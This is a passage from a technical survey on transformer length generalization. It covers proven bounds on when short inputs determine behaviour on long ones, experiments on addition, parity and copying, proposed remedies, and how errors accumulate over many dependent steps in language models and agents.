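Chen and colleagues had found computable bounds for some programs of depth two, but only of a restricted kind. These programs cannot compare a difference with a constant, which the bracket program does with `<= 4`. Yang and colleagues proved that they cannot recognise balanced brackets of limited nesting depth.

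The undecidability result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that training tends to produce networks whose first error occurs only on astronomically long inputs. As with distributed systems, restricted kinds of network may still have a provable cutoff.

### Rounding inside attention

A bound does exist if the transformer also rounds inside attention. Suppose the smallest positive number it can represent is one thousandth. If a position spreads its attention evenly over a million others, each share rounds to zero, and the network can no longer count them.

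Yang and colleagues showed that these fixed-precision transformers match the C-RASP programs that add counts but never subtract them. Such a program can test whether a string has at least 1,000 `a`s, but not whether it has more `a`s than `b`s. It also can't recognise balanced brackets, even when the nesting depth is limited.

Yang and colleagues replaced counting with the word "before". For example, "at least three `a`s" becomes "an `a`, with another `a` before it, and another before that". If a program in this form accepts at least one string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the program. But removing the counts can make a program exponentially longer, since the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits and its replacement has a million steps. The bound on the string's length is therefore exponential in the size of the original program.

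No better bound is possible in the worst case. A program that accepts only strings with exactly 1,000,000 `a`s and a program that rejects every string agree on all strings shorter than 1,000,000 characters. Adding one binary digit to the constant can double the length at which the two programs first differ.

| Models | Measure of size | String length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Number of states, *c* | 2*c* − 2 |
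| Context-free grammars | Length of the grammar | No computable bound |
| C-RASP, one layer | Largest constant, *T* | Proportional to *T*² |
| C-RASP, two layers, restricted | *T* and the number of inner counts, *K* | *T* to a power proportional to *K* |
| C-RASP, two or more layers | Length of the program | No computable bound |
| C-RASP without subtraction | Length of the program | Exponential in the length |

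In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured strings by the length of a compressed description, such as "`a` repeated 1,000,000 times" for a string of a million `a`s. With this measure, the bound for programs without subtraction is only polynomial in the length of the program. They also proved that deciding whether such a program accepts at least one string is NP-complete, like SAT. A solver might therefore check a program of moderate size without testing strings one by one, much as Alloy does for designs. However, the known method for converting a transformer into such a program can make the program exponentially large.

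### Two transformers that agree up to length *C*

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, gave a bound directly in terms of a transformer's dimensions. If two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string of up to *C* tokens, they agree on every string. *C* is the smaller of these two numbers:

```
C0 = r × (L × D × f^(h+1) + L' × D' × f^(h'+1)) + 1
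C1 = (r × L + v) choose v
```

*L* is the number of layers in the trained network, *D* is how many numbers it keeps for each position, and *h* is how many of these each attention head handles. *L*′, *D*′ and *h*′ are the same quantities for the reference network, which must not be larger than the trained one. The vocabulary has *v* tokens, and each number in the calculation can take *f* different values. *r* is the number of earlier positions needed to make the sum in attention overflow when each contributes the same positive amount. After that, a further position makes no difference.

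The proof relies on the fact that a fixed-precision network can only accumulate information about the past. Each position attends only to earlier ones, so its values don't change as the string gets longer. Because there are finitely many possible values, the earlier positions fall into finitely many kinds, and attention depends only on how many there are of each kind, with each count capped at *r*. These capped counts never fall, so the network behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state it has left.

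Running both networks side by side gives a single automaton, which enters a permanent "disagreement" state as soon as their outputs differ. In the shortest string that leads there, every token must change the automaton's state, because deleting a token that didn't would give a shorter string that also leads to disagreement. The string therefore can't be longer than the largest number of state changes the automaton can make.

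For example, suppose one network outputs whether the string starts with `a` and later contains a `b`, and the other outputs whether it starts with `a` and later contains a `b` followed by another `a`. Their outputs differ on `aaaab`, which meets only the first network's condition. Deleting the second, third and fourth `a`s changes neither output and leaves `ab`, the shortest counterexample.

The formula for *C*₀ counts the possible moves. Each layer of the trained network has at most *D* × *f*^(*h*+1) counts, and each count can rise *r* times. The same holds for the reference network, and the final 1 in the formula is for the move into disagreement. *C*₁ comes from counting the contexts in which each letter can have appeared. It doesn't depend on the network's width, but it grows quickly with the size of the vocabulary.

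### How large the bounds are

Suppose both networks have two layers, *D* is 8, *h* is 4, numbers can take 16 values and *r* is 5, so that *r* × *L* is 10. With a two-letter alphabet, *C*₁ is 66, so if these networks differ at all, they differ on some input of at most 66 letters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *C*₁ is about 2.7 × 10⁴⁰, and *C*₀ is the smaller bound, at 167,772,161 tokens.

Even a limit of 66 letters is too large for an exhaustive check. There are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ strings of up to that length, so running them all at a million strings per second would take almost five million years.

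The cutoffs for a real language model are too large to be useful. With the common choices of 16-bit numbers and 128 of them per attention head, the factor *f*^(*h*+1) alone is about 10⁶²¹. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *C*₁ is already about 10³¹² when *r* × *L* is 100. A model that accepts at most a million tokens has a trivial cutoff of a million, so a theorem with a larger *C* adds nothing. The cutoffs of some broadcast protocols are just as impractical.

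Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are useful for predicting how the required length changes, not for calculating it for a specific model. Better proofs could reduce the bounds, but not below a certain point, because they also constructed pairs of two-layer networks that agree on every string of up to *k* + 1 tokens and disagree on every longer one. These networks use numbers with about 4*k* possible values. With 65,536 possible values, the most that 16 bits can represent, the first disagreement comes after roughly 16,000 tokens.

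The two networks differ because an overflow makes one network's attention output drop to zero when there are more than *k* earlier positions, while the other network uses its second layer to correct this. This is a deep bug like those caused by counters in ordinary software, and checking short strings would never reveal it. In another construction, every two extra layers delay the first difference by one token, so any general bound has to grow with both depth and precision.

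### Random strings just above the bound

Training and testing normally use a sample of strings, and a sample of strings of length *C* can be almost useless. Suppose every token is equally likely at each position. In the worst case, only one of the *v* tokens advances the automaton at each step, so a random string of length *C* advances it *C* times with probability 1/*v*^*C*.

Henry and colleagues calculated how the number of random training strings their guarantee requires depends on the strings' length. Let *N*₀ be the number that would be enough if the strings were extremely long. The guarantee requires *N*₀ × *v*^*C* strings at length *C*, but at most 2*N*₀ at length *v* × *C*. For two letters and a *C* of 66, that means about 7 × 10¹⁹ × *N*₀ strings of 66 letters, or at most 2*N*₀ strings of 132 letters. Below length *C*, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

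The same calculation applies to testing a finished network. Suppose two networks with a *C* of 66 disagree on 1% of random strings of some length greater than 132 letters. However long those strings are, the networks also disagree on at least 0.5% of random 132-letter strings, so a thousand random tests at that length would have a 99% chance of revealing the difference. But if the networks disagree on only one long string in a trillion, the tests would almost certainly miss it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the test strings would also have to be 50,000 times as long as *C*.

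To test whether ordinary training behaves similarly, Henry and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of task. The networks had to determine whether a string had switched between `a`s and `b`s a certain number of times, whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared, or which letters had already followed the current one. The researchers counted only networks that fitted all their training examples.

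Tasks that need a larger reference network required longer training strings and more of them. In tests on strings five times as long as those in training, a moderate increase in training length could replace a large increase in the number of strings. The size of the trained network had little effect, although the formulas depend on it. These results support the predicted trade-off between length and number, but the experiments didn't test the value of *C*.

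Zetzsche and colleagues compared two tasks that need programs of different lengths. In the first, a network had to recognise strings with more than *k* `a`s. In the second, it had to recognise strings with an even number of `a`s up to 2*k*. A C-RASP program for the first task only has to contain the number *k*, while a program without subtraction for the second must be at least proportional to *k* in length. With *k* at 64 and training strings of up to 256 letters, accuracy on strings of 513 to 768 letters was 98.4% for the first task and 74.2% for the second.

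This fits the theory, in which longer programs may require many more training strings. However, for *k* of 16 or more, the networks trained on even numbers also made mistakes at their training lengths, so length explains only part of the gap.

### Replacing a long input with a short one

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, use a different argument, which allows the two models to differ slightly. For any long string, they construct a short one on which each model gives nearly the same output as on the long one. So if the models nearly agree on all short strings, they also nearly agree on the long one.

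Suppose a one-layer transformer attends equally to a million tokens, of which 30% are `a` and 70% are `b`. Its attention output is an average that depends only on these proportions, so a string of three `a`s and seven `b`s gives the same average. Finding one short string that preserves the averages of two models at once is harder, since they may attend to different tokens.

For one layer, strings up to a length proportional to the larger of these two numbers are enough:

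```
2^(p/g)   and   S² × P⁷ × v⁶ × t² / e²
```

Here *p* is the precision in bits, and *g* is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and the next. *S* measures the size of the weights, *v* is the vocabulary size, and *e* is the allowed error. The model's information about position repeats every *P* tokens, and its attention can favour nearby tokens only up to a distance of *t*.

Halving the gap *g* squares the first number. With 16 bits, it rises from 65,536 at a gap of 1 to more than four billion at a gap of 0.5. The second number includes the factor *v*⁶, which is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ for a vocabulary of 50,000.

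Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for two layers with unlimited precision, choosing the short string at random and showing that some choice must work. This seems to contradict the impossibility result for two layers. According to Yang and colleagues, the results probably differ because Izzo and colleagues limit how sharply each layer's output can change when its input changes slightly. The programs that encode equations must test whether two counts are exactly equal, which seems to require an abrupt change in output.

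### What the assumptions cost

Henry and colleagues assume that the order in which attention adds numbers doesn't affect the result. It can in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so their theorem applies to an idealised network, even if the real one uses the same number of bits. Fixed-precision transformers also can't express everything that trained ones learn. For example, no fixed-precision transformer can decide whether `a`s outnumber `b`s in strings of every length, but real transformers trained on this task often generalise well to longer strings.

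The theorem also covers only networks without positional encodings, which tell most language models where each token is in the input. Deleting a token shifts every later token one position earlier, and a network that uses positions may then treat those tokens differently, so the argument that every unnecessary token can be deleted no longer works.

As a partial substitute, Henry and colleagues allow some attention heads that see only the last *W* tokens. *C*₁ no longer applies, and *C*₀ grows by a factor of about *WL* + 1. Random strings also become less informative, because advancing the automaton may now require a particular sequence of *WL* + 1 tokens instead of a single token.

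The results about training describe idealised learners. One draws random weights repeatedly until a network fits all the training examples, and another may return any network that fits. Real training may favour quite different solutions. This possible difference matters for predicting whether training will succeed, but not for checking a finished network, because the theorem about *C* holds for any two networks, however their weights were chosen.

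For a tester, the most restrictive assumption is that some small transformer has the correct behaviour. No fixed-precision transformer can correctly decide, for strings of every length, whether the number of `a`s is even. An automaton for this task must switch between "even" and "odd" indefinitely, but the automaton of a fixed-precision transformer can't return to a state it has left. A network could be right on every string up to length *C* and still fail on a longer one, because *C* only limits where it can first differ from another fixed-precision transformer. For most tasks people give language models, nobody has a correct reference network of any kind.

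For some narrow properties, the bound depends only on the network being checked. One example is that the network never gives a particular token the highest score at any position. The automaton can then stop when that token gets the highest score, instead of when two outputs differ, and the rest of the argument still works. The bound becomes *r* × *L* × *D* × *f*^(*h*+1) + 1, which is 83,886,081 tokens with the small dimensions used above.

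## Experiments on inputs longer than those in training

Researchers can directly check whether short inputs represent longer ones by training a network only on inputs up to a certain length and testing it on longer ones. If the network still answers correctly, it has achieved length generalization. These experiments measure what ordinary training tends to produce, whereas the proven bounds on length cover the worst case.

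### Early results on addition and parity

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained Google's T5 language models to add. They put a marker after every digit to show its place, so 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". Three models trained on numbers of up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit numbers. A model with 770 million weights, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit numbers, depending on when during training the researchers tested it.

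Training on longer numbers helped some models much more than others. The table shows accuracy on a test in which about 90% of the numbers had 60 digits.

| Weights | Trained on up to 60 digits | Trained on up to 50 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 220 million | 100% | 86.2% |
| 770 million | 99.9% | 44.2% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 98.8% |

Many of the wrong answers were too short. In one, the model wrote the first 23 place markers correctly, skipped ten digits by jumping from 10e38 to 10e27, and then continued correctly down to 10e0.

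Larger models don't always do better, although the largest T5 model did best. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) further trained four language models with 244 million to 64 billion weights. One task, known as parity, was to decide whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The training strings had 10 to 21 bits. On longer strings, all four models failed in much the same way.

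Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) reported in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that transformers could add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. They wrote the digits in reverse, because carrying starts from the last digit. They also labelled digits in the same place with the same letter, so that 42 + 39 = 81 would become a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 before reversal. After training on up to 40 digits, the best of ten networks scored over 98% on 100-digit numbers. Networks trained on up to 30 digits reached only 45 digits, and those trained on up to 10 didn't get beyond 10.

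### Why a perfect score in training predicts so little

The ten networks differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect on numbers of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on 100-digit numbers varied widely. Changing the order of the training examples also had a large effect on that accuracy.

Training changes the weights only to reduce errors on the training examples. Once a network gets those right, training does little to favour a general method of addition over one that fails at 41 digits, so the method the network uses can depend on accidents such as its starting weights. More training doesn't reliably fix this. In the T5 experiments, accuracy on longer numbers eventually began to fall as training continued, while accuracy within the training range still reached 100%.

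This pattern contradicts the small-scope hypothesis. If most faulty networks failed on some input of 40 digits or fewer, a network that passed every test up to 40 digits would usually work at 100 digits too. Instead, training had removed the errors on short inputs but left many of the networks with errors on long ones.

However, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues tested only 1,000 sums at each length, and there are about 8 × 10⁷⁹ pairs of 40-digit numbers, so some networks may have failed on rare short sums that weren't tested. A network that got all 1,000 right at some length probably fails on less than about 0.3% of sums of that length. By contrast, two of the runs got almost every 100-digit sum wrong. In the other runs, over 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

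### Positions, attention and shortcuts

One cause of these failures is the positional encoding. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, isolated its effect in a network with a single attention head. The network had to copy the second-to-last token. Training inputs had 8 to 16 tokens, and test inputs had up to 48.

When the model used a separate list of learned numbers for each position, as GPT-2 does, accuracy fell from 100% within the training range to about 7% on longer inputs, where guessing would give 5%. Training had never adjusted the numbers for positions after the sixteenth, and stretching the learned positions to cover longer inputs didn't help.

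Rotary encoding, a common alternative, makes attention depend on position only through the distance between tokens. The network therefore attended most to the correct token at every length and with every random seed, but its accuracy still fell to 83% at 48 tokens.

The remaining loss came from attention spreading over more tokens. Every token gets some attention, however irrelevant it is, so each additional token leaves less for the right one. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the share that the right token receives in an input of *L* tokens:

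share ≈ 1 / (0.82 + 0.022 × (*L* − 1))

The formula gives a share of about 87% at 16 tokens and 54% at 48. If it held at 1,000 tokens, the share would be 4%. This kind of failure grows gradually with input length, so it is hard to see on short inputs.

Han and Chai (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, predicted the effect of an encoding before training. In 2,625 measurements of trained single-head models, their calculation correctly separated the combinations of encoding and task that generalized from those that didn't. The calculation covers only tasks where position alone determines which tokens matter, which excludes addition and sorting.

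A third cause is a shortcut that happens to work on the training inputs. Anil and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network only on 30-bit parity strings with 10 to 20 ones. Its accuracy on 30-bit strings was 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. The network had apparently learned to count the ones and match each count seen in training to an answer. For other counts it tended to repeat one answer, which is right for every second count.

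This shortcut also failed on strings with fewer than ten ones, so checking strings with few ones first would have exposed it. A tester who used string length as the scope would have had to search among the 2³⁰ strings of 30 bits, because shorter strings would have differed from the training data in length as well as in the number of ones.

### The short-program conjecture

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers can learn well enough to generalize to longer inputs. They defined RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

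Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must describe how to do it, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

In counting, for example, the network is given 2 and 5 and must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this at any length by comparing the last number written with the end of the range, then either stopping or writing the next number. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks didn't generalize at all, as the third condition predicts.

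Copying a string provides a closer comparison. If every token is different, the network can search the original string for the last token it wrote, then write the one that follows. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied such strings of 50 tokens perfectly. If the string contains only two different tokens, each occurs many times, so the network has to keep track of exact positions. RASP-L has no short program for that, and the networks failed on strings longer than those in training.

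The best evidence comes from changing a task so that a short program exists. For parity, Hattie Zhou and colleagues had the network write a symbol for "even" or "odd" after each 1 in the string. These intermediate results, called a scratchpad, let the network make one small update at a time. With training strings longer than 35 bits, most of 20 runs were perfect on 50-bit strings. Without the scratchpad, accuracy was no better than chance on strings only five bits longer than those in training.

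They made a similar comparison for addition, using sums such as 381 + 619 in which a carry passes through every digit. With matching labels on the digits, most networks trained on more than 40 digits solved such sums at 50 digits if they wrote the answer in reverse. None generalized when writing the answer in the usual order, which takes a much longer program. When the training data included more sums with long carries, networks could generalize in the usual order too.

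*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that training a large network from random starting weights may not find a short program, even if one exists, because such a network mixes many calculations together.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran the most systematic test, in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. For each task, they trained 135 networks, one for each combination of three network sizes, nine positional encodings and five random seeds. They counted a task as solved if any one network scored at least 90% at every size, after adjusting for guessing.

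They compared the results with seven theories, including one based on C-RASP, the counting language used in the proofs about length. C-RASP predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes correctly, more than any other theory. It was wrong in both directions:

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, nested at most four deep | Success | Failure |
| Two kinds of bracket, nested at most four deep | Success | Failure |
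| Find the previous occurrence of a token and write what followed it | Failure | Success |

The third task is possible because attention can select a token by its content, an operation that C-RASP doesn't represent. RASP-L includes this operation, so the result counts against C-RASP rather than the original conjecture. But the conjecture's predictions then depend on the choice of language, and if the language were adjusted after each failure, the conjecture would predict little.

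Even a correct prediction that transformers can generalize to longer inputs is weak evidence that a particular network will. C-RASP correctly predicted that transformers could generalize on strings of one kind of bracket with unlimited nesting, but only one of the 135 networks did so.

A network may also fail as predicted, but for a different reason. C-RASP has no program for parity, so transformers were expected to fail on longer strings. But the networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained on eight-bit strings scored only 50% to 59% even on their training examples. There are just 256 such strings, and a transformer could in principle memorise the answers, so the networks probably failed because training did not find a solution. Testing them on eight-bit strings would be enough to reveal this failure.

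Both the existence of a C-RASP program and its length matter. C-RASP can express parity if the number of ones has a fixed limit, but earlier experiments found failures with limits as low as 50. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute these failures to the length of the program, as they do for the result of their own test on even numbers of `a`s.

### Remedies

Some remedies make long inputs more closely resemble those in training. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) gave tokens random positions during training, including fractions, so that the positions in a longer input would not be new. This improved results on length-generalization tasks and worked with several existing encodings. No encoding is best for every task. In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, the only network that generalized on unlimited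 brackets had no positional encoding, while copying what followed an earlier token worked with relative positions.

Scratchpads can fail if the network can't find the right part of a longer input. When Anil and colleagues trained models to write out the steps for parity, even the early steps went wrong on strings longer than those in training. They concluded that irrelevant tokens were the main cause. Showing a large model a few worked examples in the prompt helped much more than this training did. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) also used a scratchpad for parity, with training lengths of 10 to 40, and generalization was much worse without a special scheme for linking positions.

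Training on a related task can also extend the range of lengths a network can handle. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks were trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do simpler versions of addition on up to 32 digits. Some could then add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, but results varied greatly between five random seeds. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the longest length in the training data for either task.

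Recursive self-training extends the length of input a network can handle one step at a time. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, first trained a network with 14 million weights on correct sums of up to 16 digits. The network then answered 17-digit sums, trained on its own answers, and repeated this with 18-digit sums. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, with the digits written in reverse order.

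Mistakes accumulate if the network trains on too many wrong answers. For multiplication, the researchers trained five networks and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For five-digit by six-digit problems, this raised the accuracy of the new training data from 31% to 93.3%. They also discarded answers that were suspiciously short. Without filtering, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was 13.7% after seven rounds. With both filters, the networks reached nine-digit by nine-digit problems.

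By the end, these networks had trained on long inputs, so a perfect score at 100 digits doesn't mean that 16-digit sums determined their behaviour at 100 digits. The method works because networks are often right on inputs slightly longer than those they have trained on, and it would fail if accuracy dropped sharply at the first new length.

Looped transformers instead apply the same layers repeatedly, which is closer to how a program's loop works. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reports that looping improved accuracy on an artificial language when inputs were longer than those in training. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined how two such models follow a chain of relations, such as finding a person's employer and then the employer's home city. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens, enough for 11 steps.

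One model still carried out the fourteenth step correctly 93.8% of the time. A signal in its internal activity marked which relation to use next. Replacing that signal with the one for a relation already used cut accuracy to 9.4%, and restoring it brought accuracy back to 93.8%. On much longer chains such signals weakened, and the models rarely corrected their own errors. They also sometimes reached the right answer through a shortcut, without representing every intermediate result. A correct answer on a longer input therefore doesn't prove that the network is using the intended method.

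The largest increase in length comes from *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which trains a system to calculate through a series of small actions, each writing a symbol and moving. After training on numbers of at most five digits, several runs reached the test limits of 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, which required tens of millions of correct actions in a row. Success depended on the training schedule.

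The table compares the remedies that have clear figures.

| Source and task | Longest correct examples in training | Longer test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, reversed addition | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% in the best of ten runs |
| Lee and colleagues, reversed addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | Nearly perfect after self-training |
| Lee and colleagues, ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Over 98% after self-training with filtering |
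| Lee and colleagues, copying | 10 tokens | 120 tokens | Perfect after self-training |
| Liang and colleagues, chains of relations | 11 steps | Step 14 | 93.8% |
| *Differentiable Exact Learning*, addition | 5 digits or fewer | 5,000 digits | Several runs reached the limit |

It is still hard to make standard transformers work reliably on inputs much longer than those in training, even with carefully tuned encodings, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

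### Large language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks on formal tasks. Researchers choose addition or parity because a computer can produce the right answer at any length, which isn't possible for a summary of a long document or advice about a complicated problem. They also know the range of lengths a small network was trained on, whereas outsiders rarely know the length of the longest example of a task in a large language model's training data.

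Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models on inputs of size 8 to 128, with written reasoning switched off. The models succeeded reliably only on tasks that required spotting a single item. They could sometimes tell which of two symbols was more common in a short input, but not in a long one. Small transformers trained for that task succeeded on inputs up to size 256.

When GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128. It failed on binary addition and on a task that combined three lookups. It also failed on brackets, probably because of the unusual answer format. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these results don't show how well the strongest current models do.

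A model with tools can also write and run a short program to compute a long sum. The length of the numbers then affects the model much less, and any mistake in the program is an ordinary software fault, which small cases are much more likely to expose.

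## Errors over many dependent steps

A language model can handle every kind of step well and still fail a long task, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the result. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
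|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.3% | 50% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the longest task a model completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that hardly shows on a short test can therefore make the longest feasible task ten times as long.

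A model that makes one error in a thousand steps passes a ten-step test 99% of the time, but completes a 10,000-step task only about once in 22,000 attempts. Short tests can still reveal the fault if they are repeated, because an error can occur at any step. Running the ten-step test 500 times has a 99% chance of revealing it. Repeating short tests would not reveal a deep bug such as the Boeing 787's overflowing counter, which only a long run can trigger.

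### Puzzles of increasing size

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used a version of this model to argue that transformers would fail at tasks with many dependent steps. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones.

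Dziri and colleagues then examined the models' written working. When an intermediate result was wrong, the model had more often calculated correctly from a wrong earlier result than made a new mistake. But even when a model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised many of the answers.

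Those models are long out of date. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested newer ones that write out long reasoning before they answer. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

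Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves), began to fail with eight (255 moves), and scored about zero with a few more. The *pⁿ* model can produce a drop this steep because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With an error rate of 0.5% per move, success would fall from 86% at five disks to 28% at eight and 0.6% at ten.

Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, though at a constant rate the first mistake should come after the same number of moves on average. In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, it failed with only three pairs, a case that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples of this puzzle were rare in its training data. Testing small cases first would have revealed this failure.

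Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment partly measured limits on output length. At about ten tokens a move, a list of moves for 13 disks does not fit in 64,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before that point, but argued that they were choosing to cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen also noted that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it.

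These objections invalidate the results for the largest river puzzles and may explain some incomplete answers. They don't explain why a model makes an illegal move early in a puzzle that it has room to finish. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. The models could therefore produce the method, but Shojaee and colleagues had found that putting it in the prompt didn't help models carry it out move by move.

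### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires little more than carrying out a plan. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning and no facts learned in training.

Nearly all the tested models got the first turn right. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns with no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the assumption that *p* stays the same.

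The conversation gets longer with each turn, and that alone can cause errors. To separate this effect from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the model's previous answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers increased. Larger models were no less prone to this than smaller ones.

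Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns reduced the problem, while telling them to check their own work didn't fully remove it.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the largest number of words that a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If *pⁿ* holds, that number implies an error rate for each step:

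| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even very large models of that time couldn't reliably process more than six words in a turn. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much better results on dependent steps for GPT-6 Astra, a late-2026 model, also without written reasoning. It probably has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

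*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that an agent's risk of failure per step rises as it works. Its projections are hard to interpret, though. It gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%.

### Recovering from mistakes

The formula *pⁿ* underestimates the chance of success if a model can notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose work that is on track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and work that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *c*. Over a long task, the chance of being on track approaches *c*/(*c* + *e*), the level at which work goes wrong as often as it recovers. With *e* at 1% and *c* at 9%, this limit is 90%, whereas *pⁿ* falls towards zero as the task gets longer.

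Dziri and colleagues derived the same limit but drew a pessimistic conclusion. They treated recovery as luck, as when a wrong calculation happens to give the right number, and so took *c* to be much smaller than *e*. This assumption is reasonable for a multiplication done in one pass. A programming agent that runs its code and sees an error message can recover far more often, unless the mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

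Self-correction without such feedback can do harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider can make it abandon correct answers, which increases *e* as well as *c*. It recommends counting both the answers a correction step spoils and those it repairs.

### Measuring length in human time

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR does this with tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent that recovers from its errors during a run can still succeed, so being able to recover can raise its time horizon.

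Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is the *pⁿ* model with minutes as steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under this constant-risk model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR originally measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives that month's figures as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between these two, so the measurements are too uncertain to rule out a constant risk.

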